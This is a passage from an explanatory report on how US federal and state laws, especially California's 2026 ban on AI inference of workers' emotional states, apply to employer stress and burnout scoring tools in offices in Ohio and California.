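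The court left the rest of the 2016 rules in place, and these matter more for a stress tool. An employer may not require workers to take part, deny them insurance if they don't, or retaliate against them. It must tell them in a notice what information it will collect and who will receive it. The programme must be reasonably likely to improve health, which would be hard to show for a tool that collects scores but offers no follow-up or advice. The employer may generally receive the information only in a combined form that is not reasonably likely to identify anyone. This allows a group report on a large department, but probably not one that lets a manager work out the score of a worker who has left by comparing it with an earlier report.

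### Treating someone as disabled because of a score

An employer can also break the ADA by how it uses a score. Suppose a manager sees that a worker has scored above 80 for two months, concludes that she is depressed and gives a promotion to someone else. The ADA protects her even if she is healthy, provided the firm treated her worse because it believed she had an impairment.

Congress made such claims much easier in 2008, when it broadened the definition of disability. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* carries a notice that its text predates that change. Since 2009 the worker no longer has to show that her employer thought the condition limited her life in any important way. The employer has a defence if the condition is both minor and likely to last six months or less, which would cover a cold but probably not depression.

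She would find it hard to prove what the manager believed. If he thought only that a house move was causing her stress, he may not have believed she had an impairment. The dashboard's label could therefore matter a good deal, because "possible depression" names an impairment and "stress: 84" does not.

The ADA's ban on discrimination has a gap for forecasts of illness. In *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway* (2019), a railway refused to hire a man because it feared that his obesity would lead to sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease. The Seventh Circuit held that the ADA doesn't cover a decision based on an illness the person might develop later. By that reasoning, an employer could reject a worker labelled "high burnout risk" and claim that it considered the worker currently healthy. The GDPR's definition of health data, by contrast, includes future health. The gap affects only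 the discrimination claim, so the worker could still argue that the score was an unlawful medical examination.

Before suing, the worker must file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 300 days in both Ohio and California. Compensatory and punitive damages together can't exceed $300,000 per worker, even against the largest employers, but lost pay doesn't count toward that limit.

### Genetic information and false advertising

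Two other federal laws play a smaller part. One, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, forbids employers to request or require genetic information, which includes the illnesses of a worker's relatives. A tool that scans every chat message will eventually pick up one like "Mum has been diagnosed with Huntington's". The law excuses employers who learn such facts by accident, as when a manager overhears a conversation. That excuse is weaker if the firm has bought software to search messages for signs of ill health, and it would be very weak if the model used a parent's illness to raise the worker's score.

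The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which is a greater risk for the vendor than for the employer. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on ordinary text. A vendor takes a similar risk if it promises 95% accuracy based on a test on 15 nurses, or if it tells workers their scores are private and then shows them to HR. But workers can't sue under the FTC's statute, and the agency may have no case against a vendor that is honest about a poor tool.

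### California's ban on inferring emotional states

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The most important for stress tools is Assembly Bill 1883, which adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the final text. An employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees for either of two purposes:

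- recognising, inferring or predicting an individual's emotional state
- collecting neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system

Almost anything that collects data on employees' communications or behaviour counts as a surveillance tool, except a person watching them. The ban therefore covers chat messages as clearly as faces or voices, which avoids the European dispute over biometric data. It applies even if the employee consents, and no matter who sees the result. It covers both public and private employers, but the final amendments removed protection for independent contractors.

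Neural data do not include anything that software infers from non-neural information. The ban clearly covers a headset that records brain waves. This part of it probably does not cover a wristband that measures heart rate, although the nerves help to control the heart. A sensor that measures sweat on the skin is harder to classify. The first part of the ban would still cover the wristband or the sweat sensor if the employer used it to infer emotions.

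The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces a letter from the bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions. According to the letter, software checked whether call centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive, and supervisors received reports on who had needed the most prompting. Business groups answered that a blanket ban would also cover useful tools, such as systems that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. Local governments thought some of the technologies were science fiction. The committee's analyst replied that vendors were already selling them, but accepted that nobody knew whether they worked as advertised.

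### How far the safety clause goes

Under section 1581(b), the ban doesn't stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) thinks this makes a safety tool lawful only if it doesn't infer emotions or collect neural data, but HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, reported simply that the law permits such tools to ensure safety.

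The bill's history partly supports the wider reading. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences about emotions, and the successive texts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators deleted this condition. The narrow reading would also make the clause redundant, because a tool outside the ban needs no permission. However, an official summary of one draft described safety uses as exempt, and a later summary dropped those words. A wide exception would also be easy to abuse, like a wide medical exception to the EU's ban.

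A court might well take a middle position and allow a tool that watches a crane operator for signs of panic but not one that scores an accounts department. The clause would matter most for products such as the SmartCap, which the committee's analysis describes. The SmartCap reads the brain waves of mine workers and others to warn them when they are becoming too tired to work safely.

### Whether "emotional state" includes stress and burnout

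The law doesn't define "emotional state". The union federation uses the word "stressed" in the paragraph of its letter on neural devices, which it says can supposedly identify when a worker is "concentrating, tired, or stressed". *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), an article by the personnel consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, applies the same phrase to the whole law, but one consultancy's reading carries little legal weight.

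An employer could argue that California's legislators chose a narrow term, since their law uses only the word "emotional", while the EU's directive on platform work refers to an "emotional or psychological state". Burnout lasts for months and is partly physical, so it isn't an emotion in the way anger is.

The workers' side has the stronger argument that the ban covers stress detection. People ordinarily speak of stress as a feeling, and California courts generally interpret laws that protect workers broadly. The letter also describes emotion recognition as using heart rate, skin conductance and tone of voice, which are the usual inputs for stress detection. Burnout is less certain, but emotional exhaustion is central to it, and a model that predicts burnout from the mood of someone's messages almost inevitably infers an emotional state. A tool that estimates only physical tiredness probably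 falls outside the ban.

### Who enforces the ban and what a violation costs

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the text has no rule for counting violations. Barnes & Thornburg warns that the total could grow quickly if each employee or each use counts separately. Suppose the example firm has 150 workers in California. One violation per worker would cost at most $75,000. If each worker's Monday score counted as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be 150 × 52 × $500, or $3.9 million.

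The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and go to court, and public prosecutors can also sue. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages too, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that amendments in the Senate's appropriations committee removed this right. The final text still provides that "an employee" may recover the penalty, but does not specify how. Workers' lawyers will probably try the Private Attorneys General Act, another California statute, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many breaches of the Labor Code.

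The law exempts some aviation, defence and space work, but only where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

### California's rules on privacy and automated decisions

California is also unusual in giving employees the same privacy rights as consumers. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) originally exempted most data about workers, but that exemption expired at the start of 2023. The act applies mainly to businesses with yearly revenue above roughly $27 million, and a firm with 1,000 workers very likely earns more than that.

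Under the CCPA, a worker can ask a firm to let her see her data, correct it, delete it and stop selling it, with some exceptions. The act's definition of personal information includes inferences about someone's psychological tendencies, so she can ask for her stress scores. The firm has to tell her about the scoring and keep it proportionate to its purpose, but it doesn't need a lawful basis, as it would under the GDPR.

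The state's privacy agency has added rules that come closer to the European approach. A business must now carry out a risk assessment before it uses software to infer workers' health, including mental health, from systematic observation. If the scoring began before 2026, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as promotion, pay or dismissal must also notify workers beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result and, with some exceptions, let workers opt out. These further duties do not apply if a manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disagree with it.

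Another of the four laws, Senate Bill 947, covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the basis of an automated score. If an employer relies primarily on the score, a person must corroborate it with other evidence, such as appraisals or the employee's work, and the employee must receive a written notice. These provisions don't cover a manager who gives the best client to a calmer colleague, because that is neither discipline nor dismissal.

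The same law forbids employers to use automated systems to infer a protected status, such as mental disability. Since depression can be a disability, an employer that uses a tool to flag "possible depression" risks breaking this law even if a court decides that depression is not an emotional state. The privacy agency's rules also still apply.

California's disability law is also stricter than the ADA. It covers employers with as few as five workers and explicitly restricts "psychological" examinations, which weakens the argument that a burnout score is not medical. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the state's civil rights rules on automated systems in employment have applied since 1 October 2025. Under those rules, an automated test likely to reveal a disability can count as a medical or psychological inquiry.

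### Why Washington's health data law leaves workers out

On paper, Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fits a stress score better than any other American privacy law. Its definition of health data expressly includes facts that an algorithm infers from non-health information. The act also requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs, and it lets people sue.

Washington's My Health My Data Act protects only consumers, whom it defines as people acting in an individual or household context, and it excludes anyone "acting in an employment context". The act protects a Seattle worker who buys herself a stress-tracking watch against misuse of her data by the watch company, but not against an employer that estimates her stress from her typing. Most state privacy acts contain a similar exclusion. It spares employers from handling deletion requests for payroll files,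 but it also leaves out workers, who are less free than consumers to refuse monitoring.

### The Ohio and California offices compared

Ohio has no general privacy act that gives workers rights over such data, so their protection there comes mainly from federal disability law. For the California column below, we assume that stress is an emotional state and that no safety exception applies.

| Version of the tool | Ohio office | California office from January 2027 |
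|---|---|---|
| Manager version | Probably unlawful if a score counts as a medical examination; risky in any case if managers act on it | Forbidden |
| Worker-only version, on for everyone | Unlawful if it counts as an examination, because nobody volunteered | Forbidden |
| Worker-only version, off until the worker chooses it | Probably lawful, with a proper notice and no pressure to join | Forbidden |
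| Group version, on for everyone | The same problem as the worker-only version that is on for everyone | Forbidden, because the tool scores individuals first |

In Ohio, the vendor's marketing could determine the outcome under the ADA. If the vendor promises in its brochure to find burnout before it happens, a worker's lawyer will use that to show that the tool was designed to reveal mental illness. If the firm buys the same software as a measure of "work intensity" and never shows managers an individual result, the ADA may not apply, and the firm could lawfully run it without asking anyone.

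The California office has to switch off all three versions of the tool by New Year's Day. Moving the calculation to a server in Ohio wouldn't help, because the firm would still be using the tool on people who work in California. The office can still offer counselling, run an anonymous survey or count a team's late-night e-mails, because none of these requires AI to estimate how a particular person feels.
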